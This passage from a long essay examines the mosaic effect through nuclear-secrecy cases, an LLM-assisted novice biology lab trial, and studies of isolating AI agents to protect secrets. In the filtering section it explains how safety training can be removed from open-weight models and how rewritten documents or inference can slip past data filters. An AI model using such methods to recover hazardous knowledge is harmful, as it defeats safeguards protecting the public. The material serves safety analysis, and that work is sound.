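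The story has become more dramatic as it has been retold. In Time magazine's version, the government had to classify the paper and Pakistani agents tried to kidnap its writer. In Lange's version, the French and the Pakistanis telephoned to ask for a copy and Phillips politely refused. Lange doesn't mention classification, and he says Dyson and Phillips went to the press together because they thought the absence of secrets would have no effect unless it was publicised. The two men could have publicised the result while withholding the paper, so the accounts may be compatible, but the more dramatic details deserve some caution.

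The paper is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment because nobody settled whether the design would have worked. People at Princeton argued about it for months, and a good mark from a supervisor doesn't show that it would have. But the paper is also more worrying, because Phillips was one student rather than three selected researchers with doctorates, and he collected his material in much less time. If collecting and sorting the material is the hard part, his case suggests that it had already become fairly easy before search engines existed.

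The Fast Company article compares language models to Phillips and concludes that they can do what he did faster and on a larger scale. That seems right about gathering and summarising published material, but the weakness of his case also applies to models. When a model fills a gap with a plausible guess, its reader has a document that looks complete and no way of knowing whether the guess is correct. Phillips, who also had no plutonium, was in the same position.

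### The Progressive and information that is born secret

In 1979 the courts had to consider a secret assembled from open sources. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons, spent two years trying to work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb, which the government still kept secret. He thought the secrecy discouraged citizens from having opinions about the weapons. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article and sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, but the government went to court instead.

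The Atomic Energy Act has an unusually broad definition of *restricted data*, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what officials have declassified. Such information is *born secret*, meaning it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. The Livermore physicists had needed security clearances because the law would treat their own ideas as secrets. The born-secret doctrine applies to information because of its subject alone, without the revealing combination that the compilation clause requires.

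The government also argued from the mosaic effect, claiming that even public-domain information could be classified if it became immediately and directly harmful when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The defence replied that the article contained nothing a diligent reader could not find, and Morland's lawyers tried to trace his conclusions piece by piece to open sources, including children's encyclopedias.

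Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, sided with the government. He found that the article contained concepts that were not public, so his decision did not depend entirely on the mosaic argument. But he also gave weight to the work of assembling the information, which the article would pass on to readers. Even if some of the information was public, the author had needed expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and make the right guesses.

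Warren did not think that the article was a do-it-yourself guide. Building a hydrogen bomb took a large industry and resourceful scientists, and "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But he worried that a medium-sized country that already had most of what it needed might use the article to avoid failed approaches and save time. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked an idea that now seems elementary, and that nobody in the field noticed for about a year. He reasoned that a mistaken injunction could be reversed, whereas allowing publication by mistake might contribute to a nuclear war. He knew that the injunction would be the first of its kind in the country's history.

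The injunction lasted about six months. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry, physicists at another national laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen then disclosed the secret in a separate letter, which a newspaper also printed. The government dropped its case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

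The government caused part of the damage itself. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether officials leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. His account was one outsider's theory until the government sued to stop it, which gave readers reason to think he was at least partly right, just as an auditor's refusal to answer a query can reveal the answer. The lawsuit supplied some of the confirmation that Dobson and Selden could get only from weapons designers.

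Morland's case is also not a pure example of assembly from open sources. He had no clearance and no access to restricted data, but he had talked to former laboratory employees as well as reading, and the government suspected that one of them had told him something classified. In conversation, a raised eyebrow can confirm a guess that no document confirms, and Livermore had been careful to prevent such reactions.

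### Whether the text was ever the obstacle

Wellerstein's conclusion is the opposite of Warren's. He argues that if one investigator with little scientific training could discover the principle, it can't have been much of an obstacle to a government with a nuclear programme. A government without such a programme would still have needed fission weapons, materials, scientists, experience and a great deal of industry. He notes that no new country, with the possible exception of Israel, developed a hydrogen bomb between the publication of Morland's article and the end of the Cold War.

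That record fits his argument but can't prove it. Few countries were in a position to use the article, and they had political reasons not to. Warren had predicted only that a country might move faster, which would be hard to see from outside. Still, if the missing principle had been the main barrier, its publication should have made some visible difference.

Part of what the text leaves out is what historians and sociologists call *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The best-known case for its importance to nuclear weapons is Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. On this view, designers learn from practice and from colleagues who review their proposals, so a country could have every document and still lack the judgement to use them. Frank had said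 something similar at the Livermore briefings. Many people after the war believed that a few pieces of paper could transmit the secret of the bomb, but most technical people, he said, thought that transferring the understanding was much harder.

His own experiment counts against the strong form of this view. Dobson and Selden had no weapons designer to learn from, yet they produced a design that experienced designers respected. They did have the general training of excellent physicists, which is also partly tacit, but universities all over the world provide that training. They were asked only for a design, and their report supports the narrower claim that design is easier to learn from print than production is.

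Warren and Wellerstein also disagree less than they seem to. Both think the text is insufficient and the rest is expensive, but they have different readers in mind. A missing principle might be the last obstacle for a state with a fission programme, but it is the first of many for a lone student. Selden, asked decades later about terrorists, thought a bomb possible for a "really technically savvy" group with a lot of resources. What looks harmless also depends on the threat officials have in mind. Wellerstein observes that after the attacks of 2001, information about the bulky designs of the 1940s, long considered too primitive to matter, seemed more dangerous than the secrets of modern warheads, because a small group was more likely to manage the older technology.

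In 1979, the Federation of American Scientists warned in the *Progressive* case that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public needed to discuss. The nuclear cases are an uncertain guide to biology because much of the reassurance in them comes from the cost of plutonium, and biology has no single ingredient as scarce. The argument that text is not the obstacle to making a weapon therefore depends more on skill and organisation in biology, and a patient tutor might be able to teach the skill.

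### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

AI companies and governments name biological misuse among the most important emerging risks. Language models have outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but such tests don't show whether a beginner with a model could do the practical work. Until recently, most public studies with human participants tested only written plans and information searches, and the few done in a laboratory were short or had ten participants or fewer.

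Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger study. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were proxies for the skills involved in producing a virus, but used only harmless materials. Participants received goals and a stock list, which included items they didn't need, but no instructions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off.

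Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three central tasks in advance as the main outcome. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

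The first row shows no benefit, but with only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with a success rate with models anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were far lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

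The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely helped somewhat, although the interval includes no effect and a slightly lower success rate. Participants with models also got further before giving up. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. These are useful signs of partial progress, but an analysis deserves less weight when it is chosen after a disappointing main result.

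The trial gives the tacit-knowledge argument only mixed support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which is what one would expect if beginners need to watch a skilled person work. But the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, proved easier than the others, and more than half of the internet group completed it without a teacher. Video may be able to convey some skills that were once tacit. In the molecular cloning task, much of the difficulty was in getting correct information, because participants needed precise technical answers and the models often gave wrong ones.

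The trial also measured the models' help in general, rather than their help in joining sources. Both groups had the same internet access and had to assemble a procedure from scattered pages. For the group that had them, the models could assemble the procedure, but they could also explain a term, look at a photograph or suggest what had gone wrong, and the result doesn't separate these kinds of help. The requests for materials come closest to isolating assembly, because participants had to work out what they needed from what they had read. Those with models made their first request sooner but asked for the right items about as often as the others, so on this one measure the models sped up assembly without making it more accurate.

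A trial of the mosaic effect would need a third group, which received a correct, fully assembled guide but no model. If that group did no better than the people with scattered sources, assembly would not be the obstacle. If it did much better, the result would show how much a model could help by assembling the sources correctly. Researchers would have to use harmless tasks, as Hong and colleagues did.

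Real success would be rarer than in the trial, which left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory and never asked anyone to join the tasks into one project. But many participants used the models poorly. About 40% never showed a model a photograph, although four hours of training had covered such features, and more determined people might get more out of the models. The models are also more than a year old, and capabilities change within months. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. A developer assessing a newer model can use the trial to see how far written tests may overstate practical help, but not as evidence that the new model gives little help. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and held one seat on the board that approved its publication, but did not control its design.

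### What isolation can do when the model already knows

Isolation has a reasonable chance of working for the pipe company because a model given only the lease usually has no information about the presses. That advantage mostly disappears with technical knowledge, because the other pieces are in textbooks the model was trained on. An isolated worker given one part of a technical problem may recognise the whole and supply what is missing, so the second premise of the isolation argument, that no fragment is enough, is weakest here.

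The people in the nuclear cases also wanted the assembled answer, so isolating the reasoning steps would have offered little protection against them. Someone who receives several permitted answers can combine them without the system's help, and only a guard that checks the answers cumulatively might detect the risk.

One response is to limit what the model knows through *training-data filtering*, which removes documents on hazardous subjects before training begins. Developers choose the subjects to exclude, then run a program that checks every document, usually by searching for telltale words and passing doubtful cases to a classifier. They then train the model from scratch on the remaining documents. More commonly, developers train a model without this filtering and later train it to refuse certain questions.

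The difference matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Someone with a copy can train the refusals away and recover the knowledge. If the model never learned the material, that person has to find the missing documents and train the model on them. O'Brien and colleagues propose filtering for this purpose in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose subtitle describes the resulting safeguards as tamper-resistant. A person who already has the removed documents could still train the model on them, but would need the model less.

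Filters have to recognise a subject in whatever form it appears. An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* contains instructions for turning a dense scientific document into a lecture or a multiple-choice exam while keeping its technical content. A filter that caught the original paper but missed the lecture would remove very little of that content. The mosaic effect makes filtering harder still, because the filter examines documents one at a time. It can remove a document that states the hazardous conclusion, but it has no basis for removing twenty documents that each contain a harmless part of it. If it removed them anyway, the model would lose a good deal of ordinary science.

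Facts removed by filtering can come back in two ways, the simpler of which is through the context. A filtered model can still read, so it can use the missing information if it finds it with a search tool or a user pastes it in. Filtering therefore has to be combined with isolation. Isolation alone isn't enough either, because an isolated step can still use what an unfiltered model remembers.

The second way is inference during training. Treutlein and colleagues, whose models identified Paris from its distances to other cities, presented their work as a test of this weakness in censoring training data. The models that inferred a function from its inputs and outputs could also invert it and combine it with other functions, although no training example had defined it.

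It is unclear how far this applies to hazardous knowledge. The functions were very simple, whereas a technical process involves many facts of different kinds, most of them rarely mentioned. A model that inferred nine of ten facts correctly might still produce something useless. But the ability to work out a missing step from general principles also makes a model good at legitimate science, so developers are trying to increase it. A later model may therefore be able to infer what filtering kept an earlier one from learning, even with the same documents removed.

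## What isolation costs legitimate synthesis

Useful knowledge can also be scattered across sources that nobody reads together. In the 1980s Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, proposed treatments for two medical conditions without running any experiments. He combined published findings from fields whose researchers ignored each other's work. Someone who read only one field's research could not have made the connection.

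### Treatments found in the library

Swanson called such findings *undiscovered public knowledge*. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two bodies of literature complementary if together they reveal something useful that neither reveals alone. Replacing "useful" with "sensitive" gives the definition of the mosaic effect. Swanson also described scientific literature as "a vast mosaic of undiscovered connections", a phrase quoted by Bekhuis (2006) in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

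His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. Later writers reconstruct the argument in three steps:

1. A few articles on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
2. Articles on dietary fish oil, which did not mention Raynaud's, reported that it made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
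3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

This version comes from *EpiphaNet*, which describes a search tool for such connections. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a second link through platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. Platelets clump more in Raynaud's patients, and a fatty acid in fish oil makes them clump less.

Swanson published the hypothesis in 1986, and researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested it. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes their trial, in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish-oil group. The researchers concluded that fish oil helped only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease. Of 11 such patients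 on fish oil, 5 no longer had attacks in the cold test at six or twelve weeks, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. The researchers report a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but an exact test on those counts alone gives about 0.16, so chance could explain it. Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for his method, though one small trial supports it only modestly.

Swanson found eleven neglected connections between migraine and magnesium. *Role of magnesium in the pathogenesis and treatment of migraine* (2009) describes some plausible ones. A lack of magnesium may promote a wave of disturbed activity that spreads across the brain's surface, alter the release of chemical signals between nerve cells, and make platelets clump. *Magnesium in headache* (2011) calls magnesium's role in migraine well described. Doctors have tried it to prevent and treat attacks, and some recommend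 it because it is cheap and safe, though they acknowledge a lack of definitive large trials.

Finding the right connection among all possible ones is harder than these stories suggest. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested an automatic ranking based on the number of intermediate links two subjects share. Fish oil ranked 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium ranked 166th for migraine. Swanson never had to choose from such a ranking because he had not searched everything that might be connected with either condition.

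Language models now do part of this work. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) reports that traditional methods need experts at several stages and depend on standard vocabularies that favour well-studied subjects. *HypER* (2025) presents a small model that proposes hypotheses from chains of related papers. Its training included checking whether each chain was coherent. *FIG-MAC* (2026) divides the work among cooperating agents, but warns that systems based on language models may still retrieve a biased selection of papers. A hypothesis from any of these systems still needs a trial, as the fish-oil hypothesis did.

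Suppose a designer gives one isolated worker the articles on Raynaud's and another the articles on fish oil, and asks each for a summary. Only a few articles on Raynaud's mentioned thick blood, so the first worker will probably leave it out. That detail matters only to someone who knows what fish oil does. The designer could ask both workers about thick blood, but would have to guess the connection first.

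A barrier between literatures also hinders discoveries whether they are useful or harmful. Bekhuis's list of subjects in which Swanson found overlooked relationships includes fish oil, magnesium and viruses as weapons.

### Groups that never mention the decisive facts

Since 1985, psychologists have studied whether letting workers talk to one another solves this problem. That year, Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced what is now called the *hidden-profile task*, a group decision in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

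Suppose three managers of the pipe company must choose between two suppliers.

| | Known to all three managers | Known to one manager each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages of supplier A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advantages of supplier B | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each of the three managers knows the same three advantages of A but only two of B's four, so each arrives at the meeting preferring A. If they pooled what they knew, they would see that B has more advantages. But any of them can bring up A's advantages, while each of B's hidden advantages is known to only one manager, who has just heard two colleagues speak in favour of A. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis of experiments with this setup, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all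 had every fact.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether language models do any better. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, contains 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies, and a tunnel to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its footpaths but not its road. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

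- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will soon be under water, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is blocked, so North Hill is the right choice. Most of the danger is apparent only when the facts are combined, so an agent that knows only the level of the river has little reason to mention it while the bridge is still dry.

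Li and colleagues ran the tasks on 15 models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, but groups with the facts divided among them did so only 30.1% of the time, even after discussion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and about 98% with all the facts. Larger models and models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups. People had the same difficulty, but the gap was smaller. On three of the tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

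These figures show how badly groups can do when pooling facts is essential. Most tasks need it less, so the figures don't predict how often an ordinary divided system will fail. The researchers generated 57 of the 65 tasks with a model, and kept a task only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one agent's share. This selected tasks that depend on pooling and in which the shared facts favour a wrong answer.

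To find the cause, Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models started far below their scores across the benchmark, so these tasks may have been unusually hard for groups and the improvement unusually large. But the final accuracy is about what one would expect from a single agent with all the facts. The models could combine the facts well once they had them. They had failed because they agreed too early on what everyone already knew, without asking what the others might know.

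Telling agents to share information helped less than forcing them to disclose it. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 was right 23.3% of the time after ordinary discussion and 46.7% when told to share all its information. It was right 73.3% of the time when given all the facts from the start. Longer discussions eventually made results worse. Discussion also helped less in larger groups, improving accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than 1 point with seven, although only a handful of tasks tested each of those sizes.

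### Enough information and still the wrong answer

HiddenBench needs only a choice between a few options. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, examined calculations on data split among 2 to 100 agents, in 1,620 experiments with three open models. They used three kinds of task, which differ in how much the agents have to tell one another:

- In *aggregation*, each agent reports one result, such as the largest number in its share.
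- In *neighbour* tasks, each agent needs something from the agents before and after it, as when calculating a running total.
- In *reorganisation*, anything may depend on anything else, as when sorting a divided list.

The table compares groups of GPT-OSS-120B agents with a single agent that received the same data in full.

| Task | One agent, small input | Two agents | One agent, large input | Fifty agents |
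|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 96.7% | 82.0% | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| Neighbours | 90.0% | 62.0% | 30.0% | 6.0% |
| Reorganisation | 80.0% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Dividing the information among agents lowered scores least on aggregation tasks and most on reorganisation tasks. The single agent also did much worse with a large input, so difficulty coordinating explains only part of the groups' low scores. In addition, every agent had to submit the complete answer, which is harder than the usual arrangement, where only the combining step has to produce it.

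Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often receive enough information but can't integrate it. Their classification of 301 runs only partly supports this. In 86 runs, agents miscalculated although they had all the data, in one case submitting 619 instead of 620. In 90 runs, the agents didn't agree on an answer. But the most common failure, in 112 runs, was submitting an answer too early. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, and an agent that stops there doesn't have enough information to integrate. (Some runs failed in more than one way.)

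The agents usually organised themselves sensibly. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. They seemed worse at judging when they had enough information, which is hard for an agent that doesn't know what information the others have.

### Facts that are lost, never sent or never used

A divided system can lose information because the message format excludes it, the sender omits it, or the final step doesn't use it. Chu and Shen designed tests to separate these failures. Some of their agents reported only the probability of a matching connector. This is an example of the first failure, since even a better reader could not have recovered what the reports left out.

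In a test of choosing what to send, one agent had a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another had the error code to look up. If the first agent must send its message before it knows the code, the message has to cover every possible question, which takes 64 bits for the larger manual. If it learns the code first, the question takes 6 bits and the answer takes 1. With messages limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the question came first, and 74 when the manual's holder had to send entries without knowing the question.

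The gap disappeared when a program compressed the whole manual into a code short enough to send. Letting agents ask first also helps only if they do. A Gemma model left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better with questions than without them.

The final test used a manual of 1,024 entries, compressed so that all of it reached the reader. The larger Qwen model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had eight times as much room for reasoning. The message was complete in the three failed cases, so the failures came entirely from how the model used it.

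The lookup task also shows that hiding a task's purpose from one worker can expose more of the data to another. If the designer hides the error code from the worker who holds the manual, that worker has to send the whole manual, and the other worker sees 64 entries instead of one.

These were small models working on invented cases, with messages in a fixed format. The results clearly show that the three failures are different, but not how common each is in practice.

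### When divided reading does better

A better discussion procedure can recover much of the accuracy that groups lose. Li and colleagues had each agent give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds of this, each agent summarised the evidence and voted. Accuracy on the same 18 tasks rose to between 73% and 80% for three models, although nobody told the agents that their information differed.

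Babu and colleagues also built a moderator program, also called Consilience. After every message, it estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree and whether the message added anything new. It then asks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or share a fact the others haven't seen, or it calls on the agent that has spoken least. Across 12 models, groups with the best version of this moderator were right 83% of the time on HiddenBench, against 26% when agents simply took turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, still improved from 43% with turn-taking to 100% with the moderator.

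More surprisingly, the moderated groups matched or beat agents that had received all the facts at once for 11 of the 12 models, with an average lead of 13 percentage points. Babu and colleagues suggest that a model with everything in one context may overlook evidence, confuse facts or settle on an answer too soon, whereas a discussion makes it consider the evidence in stages.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The agents with all the facts voted without discussion, so they had far less opportunity to reason. The moderator also tries out possible moves in separate branches before choosing one, which multiplies the number of model calls. A fairer test would give every agent all the facts and then hold the same moderated discussion. The scores may also cover different tasks, because every score for the moderated groups is a multiple of 1/45, whereas the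 scores with all the facts fit 65 tasks. On a second benchmark, about travel plans, even groups that simply took turns scored 50%, compared with 37% for agents that had all the facts but no discussion. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from discussion rather than from dividing the facts.

Models still have trouble with long inputs. Liu and colleagues cite the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models make poor use of material far from the beginning and end of a long text. Their single agent's success on aggregation tasks fell from 96.7% to 20.0% as the input grew fiftyfold, although the divided groups did even worse. In Chu and Shen's largest lookup task, a reader that received only the requested entry was right in all 25 cases, while the reader with the whole manual and the same room for reasoning got three wrong. A model can therefore do better with less material if another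 step can select what it needs.

None of these remedies isolates the agents. The moderator draws out facts that only one agent has and puts them where all the agents can read them. By the end of a successful discussion, every agent is nearly a full-context reasoner.

### Which tasks divide cheaply

Independent look-ups are easy to divide among workers. A worker who knows the question can find the date in a lease or the cost of a trip without knowing why anyone wants it, and the answer is short. Totals, counts and maximums are also fairly easy to divide, because each worker can reduce its share to one number. Even a comparison of two dates is easy if a designer has planned for it.

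Isolation particularly hinders tasks in which the relevance of one fact depends on another. The worker with the river's level needs to know about the dam to realise that the level matters, and the worker with the Raynaud's articles needs to know what fish oil does. Writing a better summary wouldn't help, because each worker would need to know what the other knows before deciding what to include. They could pass on everything, but then the combining step would have the full context. For tasks that rely on a feel for the whole, such as translation, Wei Dai's objection suggests that even passing on everything might fail if the workers had already broken the material into pieces.

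Someone also has to decide what each worker receives, and language models are still poor at this. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models descriptions of two to six jobs and a shuffled set of 7 to 13 pieces of information. A model passed only if it gave each job exactly the pieces it needed. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%. On average, the models gave about 2.2 pieces per attempt to jobs that didn't need them, and they also left out necessary pieces.

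A single misplaced piece counts as failure, and the answer key reflects the researchers' own view of what each job needs. But both kinds of mistake matter for isolation, because an extra piece may expose a secret and a missing one may spoil the work without anyone noticing. Dividing the material also requires a person or model that can see all of it.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

Organisations accepted such costs long before they had language models. General Leslie Groves, who directed the US project to build the first atomic bombs, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that his rule was for people to know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. Groves thought the rule protected the secret and also made the project more efficient, because it kept people at their own work.

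The physicist Richard Feynman gave a less favourable account in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was separating uranium for the bomb, but the army had told its staff little about how the bomb would work. The staff were careful about how much material they stored in one place, but did not know that water slows neutrons, so that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in solution than when dry. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw how they were handling the solution and realised that it could become dangerous. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, sent Feynman to insist that the staff could not keep the plant safe without knowing the physics. The army agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

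The staff at Oak Ridge could not have asked for the missing fact, because they didn't know there was anything to ask about. Groves's rule depends on somebody knowing what each job requires, and here nobody did until a visitor from another compartment happened to see the tanks.

Feynman also described how people work less well when they don't know what their work is for. Young technicians at Los Alamos did long calculations on punched-card machines without knowing their purpose, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer obtained permission to tell them about the bomb, they began inventing better methods and finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman was telling a good story three decades later, and some of the gain may have come from experience or better organisation. Language models presumably don't need to feel that their work matters, but a model that knows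 the purpose of a calculation can also suggest a better way to do it.

Groves's side of the argument has strong evidence too. Oppenheimer had persuaded him to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work fairly freely within the laboratory. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Tighter compartments might have limited what Fuchs could reveal, though not by much, since he worked on the design himself.

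### Unshared intelligence before 9/11

The 9/11 Commission described several pieces of information that the government had failed to bring together before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa, and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not add either man to its watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo to headquarters suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The next month, FBI agents in Minneapolis began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student, without having seen the Phoenix memo.

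The Commission's final report (2004) criticised the need-to-know rule for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The Phoenix memo, for example, could not have named Minneapolis as a recipient, because Moussaoui had not yet come to the FBI's attention.

But the Commission did not think the memo would have uncovered the plot even if headquarters had distributed it promptly, though it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. The investigators also knew in hindsight which pieces mattered, whereas officials in 2001 had to pick them out from many other warnings. The case is therefore good evidence that compartments can keep useful facts apart, but not that removing the compartments would have prevented the attacks.

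The Commission also accepted that agencies have secrets to protect. It proposed that they first write each report in a version that the most people could read, without details such as the source. A reader who needed more could ask for it, and the network would check the reader's rights and record the request. This resembles Chu and Shen's lookup task with the question first, combined with a cumulative guard. The main difference from strict isolation is that people can learn that a relevant fact exists before proving that they need it.

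Wider access made leaks easier. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that the government had opened to more readers partly in response to 9/11. The State Department then cut back access to its cables.

### Why poor teamwork is not protection

The agents in HiddenBench and SILO-BENCH could share anything with one another. Strictly isolated workers can't, so isolation should usually do more harm than these experiments suggest. The nearest available figure for strict isolation is the accuracy of the HiddenBench agents before any discussion, which ranged from 8% to 22% depending on the model. Accuracy was this low partly because the shared facts in these tasks point to a wrong answer, so strict isolation would do less harm in tasks without such a decoy. The defences against Alice, the questioner who collected facts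 from several agents, also lost some useful answers, even though her agents could still reply.

Harmful facts won't necessarily stay apart just because useful ones often do. The groups in HiddenBench failed mainly because nobody asked for the decisive facts, whereas someone who wants a secret does ask, as Alice did. Once the agents had disclosed their facts, two ordinary models combined them correctly more than 90% of the time.

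The two purposes also need very different success rates. A system that finds the right answer 30% of the time is useless to someone planning an evacuation, but a 30% chance of exposure is far too high for the owner of a secret. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker still has to recognise the right answer, but for the factory in Eastmere, visiting the site might be enough to confirm it.

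Poor teamwork is also easy to fix. Li and colleagues' short procedure raised GPT-4.1 from 4% to 80% on the same tasks without changing the model. A company that relied on its agents failing to share information could lose that protection the next time someone improved the agents' instructions.
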